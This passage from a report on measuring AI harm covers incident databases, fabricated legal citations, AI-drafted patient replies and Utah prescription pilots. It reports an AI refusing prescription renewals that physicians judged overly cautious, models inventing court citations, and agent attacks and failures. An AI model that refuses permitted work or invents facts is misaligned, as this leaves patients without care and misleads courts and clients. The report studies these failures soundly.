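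Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the model as one source of evidence. They demonstrate this by reading the AIID's reports and identifying when the company Cruise began and ended its driverless service in California. But they had also analysed the state's collision data, so this example doesn't show how well experts would do without that data.

No mandatory records exist for deepfakes, so the researchers measured exposure by the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their model showed a lasting increase in risk from March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged. This result held when they changed the model's settings, but they had no independent data to check it against. Under the six-phase rules, the later period counted as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers called it "unmitigated"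 because no measure had been shown to reduce the risk.

The two projects share three authors but treat weak data differently. Abraham and colleagues assign deepfakes to a phase, while Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify deepfake scams. Their questions differ, since not every deepfake is a scam, but declining to classify is safer when nobody knows how many attempts people make.

### Incidents involving children

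Incident reports can also show how harm happens, which a tested error rate can't. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified each of 1,331 reported incidents involving people under 18 by the type of failure most directly involved.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% |
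| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Only 47 incidents (3.5%) were mainly due to a model inventing information. In many of the others, the software did what its users wanted. For example, students at a Spanish school used an app to create fake nude images of their classmates, and testing the app's accuracy would not have revealed a problem.

Assigning each incident a single type of failure hides how failures combine. At a school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues classed this as a model failure but blamed its severity on the lack of a human check before the police responded. Better software or a better procedure could have prevented the harm.

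The people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately on the type of failure. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.67, and researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. They had the most trouble with distinctions within the broad groups, such as whether someone's misuse was malicious or merely improper, so the totals in the table are probably more reliable than the finer categories.

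A larger concern is that 86% of the incidents came from the OECD monitor, which relies on news stories. Journalists can recognise a fake nude image as harmful, but they are unlikely to hear about a tutoring chatbot that gives a child a plausible wrong explanation. The study may therefore understate the share of harm that comes from model errors. Despite its title, the study also did not compare any system's benchmark scores with its incidents, so it can't show how often systems that test well go on to harm children.

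### Reports about AI agents

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records about AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. They warn that none of their counts estimates how common a failure is. Grouping the records by how each event became public shows why.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
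|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw reported by a researcher or company | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| **Total** | **487** | **184** |

Someone suffered actual harm in 38% of the records. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, that share would fall to 31% without agents becoming any safer. The registry also depends heavily on a few sources. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24% involved actual harm, but excluding the ten largest sources raises that share to 40%.

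The same problem could mislead someone into concluding that autonomy makes agents much more dangerous. In those 336 records, actual harm occurred in 8% of cases involving simple assistants and 54% of cases involving fully autonomous agents.

But 76 of the 83 records about assistants, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents, were reported flaws or research demonstrations, which rarely involve actual harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the shares across the whole registry as if every type of agent had the same mix of reports, they got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Some groups behind this adjustment contain only one or two records, so it doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either.

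## Fabricated citations in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent these citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which made the problem famous, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Researchers have tested how often models invent citations, and judges publish decisions about people who file them. Researchers can therefore compare test results with public records more directly for this error than for most others.

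### Invented and misdescribed cases

In the best-known test, Varun Magesh and colleagues examined products sold to lawyers that look up real legal documents before answering. The products gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries, a result cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The products have changed since then. The figure also counts real cases that the products described wrongly, so it doesn't measure how often lawyers would encounter an invented case.

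Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often models invent citations by giving the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models, each of which had been the default for free ChatGPT users. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the volume and page belonged to a different case. The rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

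These rates are per citation, and one invented case is enough to get the filer into trouble. If errors were independent, a filing with ten citations would contain at least one invented case 12% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and 49% of the time at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

Liu and colleagues did not count real cases that the model misdescribed. The nearest current figures come from outside law. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 test in which the newest models from four leading companies summarised documents provided to them. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%.

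### Who gets caught

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started the public database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By late November it contained 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

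People without lawyers are the largest group filing fabricated citations. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 160 US entries about them and 114 about lawyers by October 2025. The 114 cases involved 129 firms and public offices, of which half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. An AI tool was named in only 34 of these cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

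Lee's British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), has a similar pattern. Lee attributes 64% of entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear, but warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors.

People without lawyers do seem to be overrepresented. They account for 58% of the entries Pfefferkorn counted, while *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports that they brought about 17% of new federal civil cases in the US after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is rough because the database also covers state courts. People without lawyers may use AI more often, or check it less because they lack access to commercial legal databases. Judges may also examine their filings more closely. Small firms and ChatGPT also account for large shares of the records, but this may only reflect heavy use, since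 nobody knows their share of all AI-assisted filings.

Lawyers who pay for specialised products also appear in the database. Charlotin's entry for *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* describes lawyers who used Lexis+ AI, one of the products Magesh tested. Their filing cited one invented case and misdescribed two others. They told the court that the vendor had advertised "hallucination-free legal citations", but the court fined them and referred them to the bar.

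### Fines, lost claims and wasted time

The most common outcome is a warning. Of the 50 newest entries in a January 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, about 40% included a warning and 10% a fine or an order to pay costs. Langham (2026) counted 524 US cases from 2025, of which 97 led to financial penalties and 59 to disciplinary referrals.

Some penalties are much heavier. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Florida case that ended with an award of more than $85,000 in legal fees. In 2023, a court in Maine dismissed a complaint from someone without a lawyer and imposed legal costs.

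It is harder to tell how many people lose cases because of AI. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of complaints that showed signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of similar complaints that did not. The gap doesn't establish that AI caused the extra dismissals, because people with weak claims may be more likely to use AI.

Fabricated citations also harm people other than the lawyer who files them. Opposing lawyers spend time looking for decisions that don't exist, and clients may suffer for their own lawyer's mistake. A federal judge in Texas, quoted by Bloomberg Government, wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations".

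Unlike the injuries in the medical examples, fines occur only if someone catches the error. When courts check more carefully, they penalise more filers but are less likely to rely on a case that doesn't exist. If nobody notices an invented case, the filer may benefit while the opponent loses.

### Why these errors come to light

A fake citation can discredit a whole argument, so opposing lawyers who find one will usually tell the judge, who may then describe the problem in a public decision. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a trademark dispute in which opposing lawyers found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. A wrong answer to a patient about warfarin is less likely to be discovered, because no opponent is looking for the mistake.

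Opposing parties still miss some fabricated citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court refused to award sanctions to the opposing side because it had not alerted the court to the invented citations. The opposing side apparently learned of the problem only when the court raised it, according to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026). UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a federal appeal in which about half the cases cited in a brief did not exist or came from a different court than the brief claimed. The judges discovered this themselves and asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed.

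Misdescribed cases are harder to catch, because someone has to read the decision and compare it with the claim. Of the 50 January entries, 47 involved at least one invented case, and only three consisted entirely of subtler errors, such as false quotations. Yet Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that a federal appeals court said the following month that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. The database is therefore better compared with Liu's test, which counted invented citations, than with Magesh's.

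### What 220 cases imply

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* sets about 955 documented cases against roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023. That is about one in 42,000, which sounds reassuring. Charlotin also told Robert that there aren't many cases, all things considered. But most of the 40 million may have involved no AI, and the 955 include only errors that somebody caught. Rearranging the previous section's formula for recorded incidents gives the rate at which AI-assisted filings contain invented material:

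error rate in filings = recorded cases / (AI-assisted filings × share of errors recorded)

Neither number in the bracket is known. Researchers at Stanford found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Some courts require lawyers to label AI-assisted work, which could provide a count, but a critic quoted in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) expects the labels to become useless as AI is built into almost all legal software.

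UIC Law Library counted more than 220 cases in US federal courts in the first quarter of 2026. The table treats each case as one faulty filing and shows what 220 cases would imply under different assumptions.

| AI-assisted filings in the quarter | Half of errors recorded | One in 10 recorded | One in 50 recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.8% | 44% | Impossible |
| 20,000 | 2.2% | 11% | 55% |
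| 100,000 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 11% |

The possible rates differ by a factor of 125. One combination is impossible because it requires 11,000 faulty filings out of 5,000, but the others are hard to rule out. Federal courts receive about 37,800 new civil cases a quarter, by Cohen-Sasson's count, and had 633,000 pending in 2025. The top row therefore assumes about one AI-assisted filing for every eight new cases, and the bottom row assumes about one for every six pending cases.

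Liu's test doesn't narrow the range much. If filers used GPT-5.1, cited ten cases each and never checked them, about half of their filings would contain an invented case. An actual rate of 0.4% would then mean that filers had caught the problem in 99% of faulty drafts, while a rate of 44% would mean they had caught it in only about one in ten. The 220 cases are therefore compatible with filers being either very careful or very careless. Turning even a precise rate of faulty filings into a harm rate would also require knowing how each filing affected the people involved.

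### When tests and records disagree

The tested error rate and the number of recorded cases have changed very differently. The table shows Liu's results for one ChatGPT model from each year alongside Langham's US counts.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
| Invented citations in tests | About 25% | 1.23% | 6.57% |
| Recorded US cases | 11 | 37 | 524 |

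GPT-5.1 invented citations about a quarter as often as GPT-3.5, yet there were 48 times as many recorded court cases with fabricated citations in 2025 as in 2023. GPT-5.1 arrived too late to have caused most of the 2025 cases, but the models it replaced were also much better than GPT-3.5. Greater use of AI probably explains much of the growth. People also brought 55% more federal civil cases without a lawyer after ChatGPT's release, though Cohen-Sasson can't show that AI caused the rise. Recording also improved, since Charlotin started collecting cases only in 2025 and may have missed more of the earlier ones.

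The trend now appears to have reversed. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. This is plausible, and Liu's tests are not evidence against it, because the last model tested was from late 2025.

Part of the fall may disappear as older decisions reach the database. The four quarterly figures total 1,390, so the other 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. Since the database contained only 712 cases in late December 2025, about a quarter of those 944 were added later. The counts for recent quarters are likely to rise in the same way.

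Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that a federal appeals court now requires a person to review every filing that uses AI. If filers comply, fewer invented cases will reach that court even if models don't improve. Automated checkers could increase the number of invented citations on record by finding ones that courts haven't confirmed. Charlotin's own checker found at least two invented citations in a Kansas brief after the court had left open whether it contained any.

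### Auditing a random sample

Researchers could avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing filings at random and checking every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. They would not need to know which filings involved AI. They could compare recent filings with ones from before ChatGPT, and the older filings would also show how many wrong citations people produce without AI. Liu's checker found more than ten human errors in briefs from before 2022.

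*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a similar audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Its conservative estimate was 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

Courts would need a fairly large sample to estimate how often filings cite invented cases. In *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, Ash (2026) considers a careful audit of a thousand recent court documents. If the audit found invented cases in ten of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, which is already much narrower than the range in the table of assumptions.

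The share of errors that courts record is also unknown, and the audit could estimate it. Suppose researchers check 4,000 filings and find invented cases in 40, and judges had mentioned the problem in four of those 40. The recorded share would be 10%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 24%.

Software can do the first round of checking, but people have to confirm what it flags. In Liu's tests, a checker based on GPT-5 caught 84% of the planted errors. According to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, it caught every invented citation. But although half of the briefs' excerpts contained a planted error, only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. In real filings, where errors are probably rarer, false alarms would make up even more of the flags. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) shows how badly false alarms can distort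 an audit. Its first version reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. After correcting errors in how the software had extracted and classified references, the researchers put the figure at about 0.14%.

To measure harm, researchers would then have to follow the faulty filings, including those nobody had caught. They could record fines, legal costs and dismissals, and check whether any judge had relied on an invented case.

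## Building a harm estimate and checking it

Suppose a hospital answers 100,000 patient messages a year, offers its clinicians AI-drafted replies, and wants to estimate how many patients the drafts might seriously harm. Published studies provide a figure for every step of the estimate except the last.

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, measured how often clinicians use AI drafts when replying to patients. For five weeks in the summer of 2023, 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at Stanford Health Care could start a reply from a GPT-4 draft or from a blank page. On average, they chose the draft 20% of the time. The cancer doctors in Chen's study judged that 7.1% of drafts risked severe harm, and the doctors in Biro's study missed two thirds of the faulty drafts they saw.

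| Step | Share | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Patient messages answered | | 100,000 |
| Clinician starts from the AI draft | 20% | 20,000 |
| Draft risks severe harm | 7.1% | 1,420 |
| Clinician misses the error and sends it | Two thirds | About 950 |
| Patient comes to harm | 1% to 20% | 9 to 190 |

In the five-factor formula, N is the 20,000 drafts used, e is 7.1% and m is two thirds. The last row combines a and h because the patient has to act on the message and then come to harm. Its range is a guess. In Boston, one in eight of the drug errors that could have injured a patient did, while none of the 67 Kenyan patients whose clinicians followed potentially harmful AI advice came to harm.

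### Inputs that don't quite fit

Garcia and colleagues got the 20% figure by calculating a rate for each clinician and averaging the rates, so someone who answered five messages counted as much as someone who answered five hundred. The figure also excludes the quarter of replies that had no draft available. Across all replies, clinicians started from a draft about 11% of the time. Using 11% cuts the estimate by nearly half, to between 5 and 100 patients. Rates also vary between hospitals. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists live trials with rates from 12% to 36%.

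Ten gastroenterology nurses accounted for about a third of the drafts used at Stanford. Biro tested only primary care doctors, so the two-thirds miss rate may not apply to much of the real use.

The calculation also assumes that clinicians are as likely to use a dangerous draft as a good one. But they can read a draft before deciding whether to use it, and may discard the worst. If the AI wrote drafts for all 100,000 messages, about 7,100 would be dangerous. Clinicians who used one in five of these would start from 1,420 dangerous drafts, as in the table. If they used one in twenty, they would start from 355 and send about 240 dangerous messages instead of 950. However, the dangerous drafts they kept would probably contain subtler errors, which are harder to catch while editing. With a miss rate of 90%, they would send about 320.

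The figures are also old, since Chen and Garcia both studied GPT-4 in 2023. Newer models should make fewer dangerous errors, but they still leave things out. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 2026 study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, in which the researchers also tested drafts by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The drafts often left out follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while her doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. The researchers measured how far the drafts differed from doctors' replies, not how dangerous the drafts were, so their results can't replace the 7.1%.

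### Combining the uncertainties

The range of 9 to 190 reflects doubt about the last step only. To describe doubt about any figure, Mengesha and colleagues give a best guess and an uncertainty factor, u. A best guess of 100 with a u of 2 means that the true value probably lies between 50 and 200, with 95% confidence. When an analyst multiplies several such figures and their errors are independent, the uncertainty factor for the result is

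U = exp(√[(ln u₁)² + (ln u₂)² + …])

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and squaring accounts for how an overestimate of one factor often offsets an underestimate of another. The table leaves out the number of drafts used, which a hospital can count from its own logs.

| Factor | Best guess | u | Plausible range | (ln u)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that risk severe harm | 7.1% | 2 | 3.6% to 14% | 0.48 |
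| Errors that clinicians miss | 67% | 1.5 | 44% to 100% | 0.16 |
| Sent errors that harm the patient | 4.5% | 5 | 0.9% to 22% | 2.59 |

The last column adds up to about 3.2. Its square root is 1.8, and exp(1.8) is about 6. Dividing and multiplying the best guess of 43 patients harmed by 6 gives a plausible range of about 7 to 260. Multiplying the three uncertainty factors together would give 15 and a range of 3 to 640, but the true number would be near either end of that range only if all three guesses were badly wrong in the same direction.

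The average across this range is about 65 patients, well above the best guess of 43, because the range extends much further upwards than downwards. A hospital that needs an expected number of injuries, for example to set aside money for compensation, should use the average.

The chance that a sent error harms the patient accounts for 80% of the total in the last column. Learning the other two inputs exactly would reduce the combined uncertainty factor only from 6 to 5. If researchers instead traced 200 patients who had received a dangerous message and found that nine had come to harm, the uncertainty factor for the chance of harm would fall from 5 to about 2, and the combined factor from 6 to about 3. The researchers would have to study old messages, because anyone who finds a dangerous message in time has to warn the patient.

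The formula doesn't correct for inputs that use different definitions. For example, Chen's 7.1% required only one doctor's opinion. Multiplying it by a harm rate from a study that counted only errors all its graders called severe would overestimate the harm.

### When a tested error rate is enough

A hospital choosing between two versions of the software can ignore most of this uncertainty. If the same clinicians use both versions for the same messages, and N, m, a and h stay the same, these factors cancel:

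harms with version 2 / harms with version 1 = e₂ / e₁

Halving the rate of dangerous drafts would then halve the harm, whether the old version harmed 7 patients or 260. This holds only if the mix of errors also stays the same, because h depends on which errors the software makes.

*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared draft replies from the tool built into Epic's medical records software with drafts from two systems based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six clinicians rated drafts for the same 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point scale, average quality was 2.95 for Epic, 4.27 for the GPT-4.1 system and 4.39 for the Gemini system. The clinicians also thought the two newer systems' drafts would take much less effort to edit.

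These ratings are good evidence that the newer drafts are better, but not that they are safer. At Chen's rate, 51 drafts would include only three or four dangerous ones, too few for a useful comparison. Clinicians who see less need to edit may also check less carefully, and harm would fall only if the share of errors they miss rose by a smaller factor than the error rate fell. They might also use the new drafts more often, and if use doubled while the rate of dangerous drafts halved, they would start from as many dangerous drafts as before.

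Changing a system's settings can also alter the mix of errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives early results for an AI that renews prescriptions. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians initially agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Physicians therefore objected to about 15 in every 100 decisions, and more than half of their objections were to excessive caution.

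Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more renewals. Suppose this eliminated five overly cautious decisions per 100 but added two unsafe renewals. Physicians would then object to 12 decisions per 100 instead of 15, yet patients would be in more danger. Testers who expect the mix of errors to change should compare the rates of severe errors, not of all errors.

### Checking the estimate after release

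Once clinicians are using the drafts, researchers can audit a random sample of the replies sent from them. This measures e × m directly for the drafts that clinicians chose. In the worked estimate, 4.7% of replies based on a draft still contain a dangerous error when sent, so a sample of 500 should include about 24. If graders found only five, the estimate would probably be at least double the true rate. The researchers should also follow up all 500 patients, because graders can't tell from a message what the patient had left out or did next.

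The audit also needs a baseline, since clinicians make dangerous errors without AI. A staged rollout can provide one. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, gave 25 doctors immediate access to AI drafts and another 27 access later. The second group served as a comparison until it got the drafts. According to Hu and colleagues, another 70 doctors served as a control group. Doctors with access spent longer reading messages and wrote longer replies. A hospital could use the same design to compare dangerous errors and patient outcomes with and without AI drafts.

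Suppose clinicians working alone make dangerous errors in 2% of replies. To distinguish this from a rate of 4.7% with AI drafts, researchers would need about 700 replies written from drafts and 700 written without them. But clinicians may prefer to use drafts for easy messages, which would make the AI look safer than it is. Comparing all replies from clinicians who have access to the AI with all replies from clinicians who don't removes this bias. However, if clinicians with access start only a fifth of their replies from a draft, the error rates would be about 2.5% with access and 2% without. Detecting that difference would take about 12,000 replies per group, more than the 10,679 that Tai-Seale and colleagues examined in total.

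### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI diagnoses acne in adults and prescribes treatment without a doctor's visit. Patients complete a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or refer pregnant patients and those with severe acne.

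Physicians check less as the pilot proceeds. The table follows the company's plan, as reported by ABC News in *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
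| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every referral or side effect |

The AI can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians in 95% of cases, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review everything.

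If no patient comes to harm, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit for the true rate. When each patient has a chance p of being harmed, the chance of seeing no harm among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

If no harm is found among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With none among 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. In Doctronic's pilot, 250 patients are reviewed in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If no harm were found among all 1,250, the upper limit would be 0.24%.

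Some of these limits reflect physicians' work as well as the AI's, because in Nolla's first stage two physicians can stop a bad prescription before it harms anyone. If the second stage ends with the 500th patient, only 400 patients will have received prescriptions directly from the AI, and the limit for them is 0.75%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as about 500 additional patients, which would make the limit 0.6%.

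The rule also depends on someone noticing every harm. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients should help, but if half of all harms went unnoticed, the limits would double, from 3% to 6% and from 0.6% to 1.2%.

Even perfect follow-up of 500 patients would probably miss a rare harm. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance that none of the 500 would be harmed, but about 100 in a million users would be. The pilot could also miss delayed harms, because the first two stages can finish after as little as four and eight weeks. If the AI mistook a skin cancer for acne, it might be much longer before anyone found out.

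The monthly samples in the third stage can miss errors too. If two of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were dangerous, a random 10% sample would have a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Physicians who see the same photographs and answers as the AI can't correct for something the patient forgot to mention. The pilot includes only adults, so its results won't necessarily apply to other patients. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to offer the service to children from age 13.

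The 95% agreement target is a weak test over the first 100 cases. An AI that agreed with physicians 93% of the time in the long run would still have about a 29% chance of meeting it. The agreement rate also gives a harmless difference of opinion the same weight as a dangerous prescription.

The state plans some independent checks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows outside auditors to examine anonymised patient data. But the reports the office describes track agreement, referrals and complaints without a comparison group, so they can reveal problems with the service but can't show whether its patients do better or worse than similar people who see a doctor or buy a cream from a pharmacy.

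### Mistakes in published claims

A company may cite good test results from a different task than the one its product does. Before the Utah renewals began, Doctronic gave regulators data showing that its AI's treatment plans matched physicians' decisions in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to IT Brief UK. In the pilot, the AI instead decided whether to renew prescriptions, such as those for blood pressure tablets, and physicians initially agreed with 91% of the renewals. A second physician often agreed with the AI when the first had not, which raised the figure to 97%, so the lower initial figure doesn't prove that the AI did worse. Readers can spot this mistake by comparing the test cases with what the product does.

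Companies also treat large numbers of test cases as evidence about patients. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tried its system on more than 10,000 cases before launch and that "this has already been tested out". Such a test can measure an error rate precisely, but not how many patients are harmed. Companies that make this kind of claim usually report how many cases they tested but not how many patients they followed.

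Another mistake is to treat a lack of reported harm as evidence of safety. Garcia and colleagues reported "no adverse safety signals", but they set out to measure draft use, time, and clinicians' opinions and well-being. Clinicians in the pilot used about 1,400 drafts. Even if researchers had followed every patient and found no harm, by the rule of three the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.2%, the same as the best guess of 43 harms in 20,000 drafts. Anyone who claims that nobody was harmed should report how many patients they followed, for how long, and how they looked for harm.

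People can also misstate what a percentage counts. Hu and colleagues write that about 7% of AI drafts in Chen's study posed a risk of severe harm or death, but the figure is a share of assessments, not of drafts. A news story that changed "posed a risk" to "harmed patients" would make a much larger mistake, because the worked estimate's best guess is that only about one in 33 of the dangerous drafts clinicians use harms someone.
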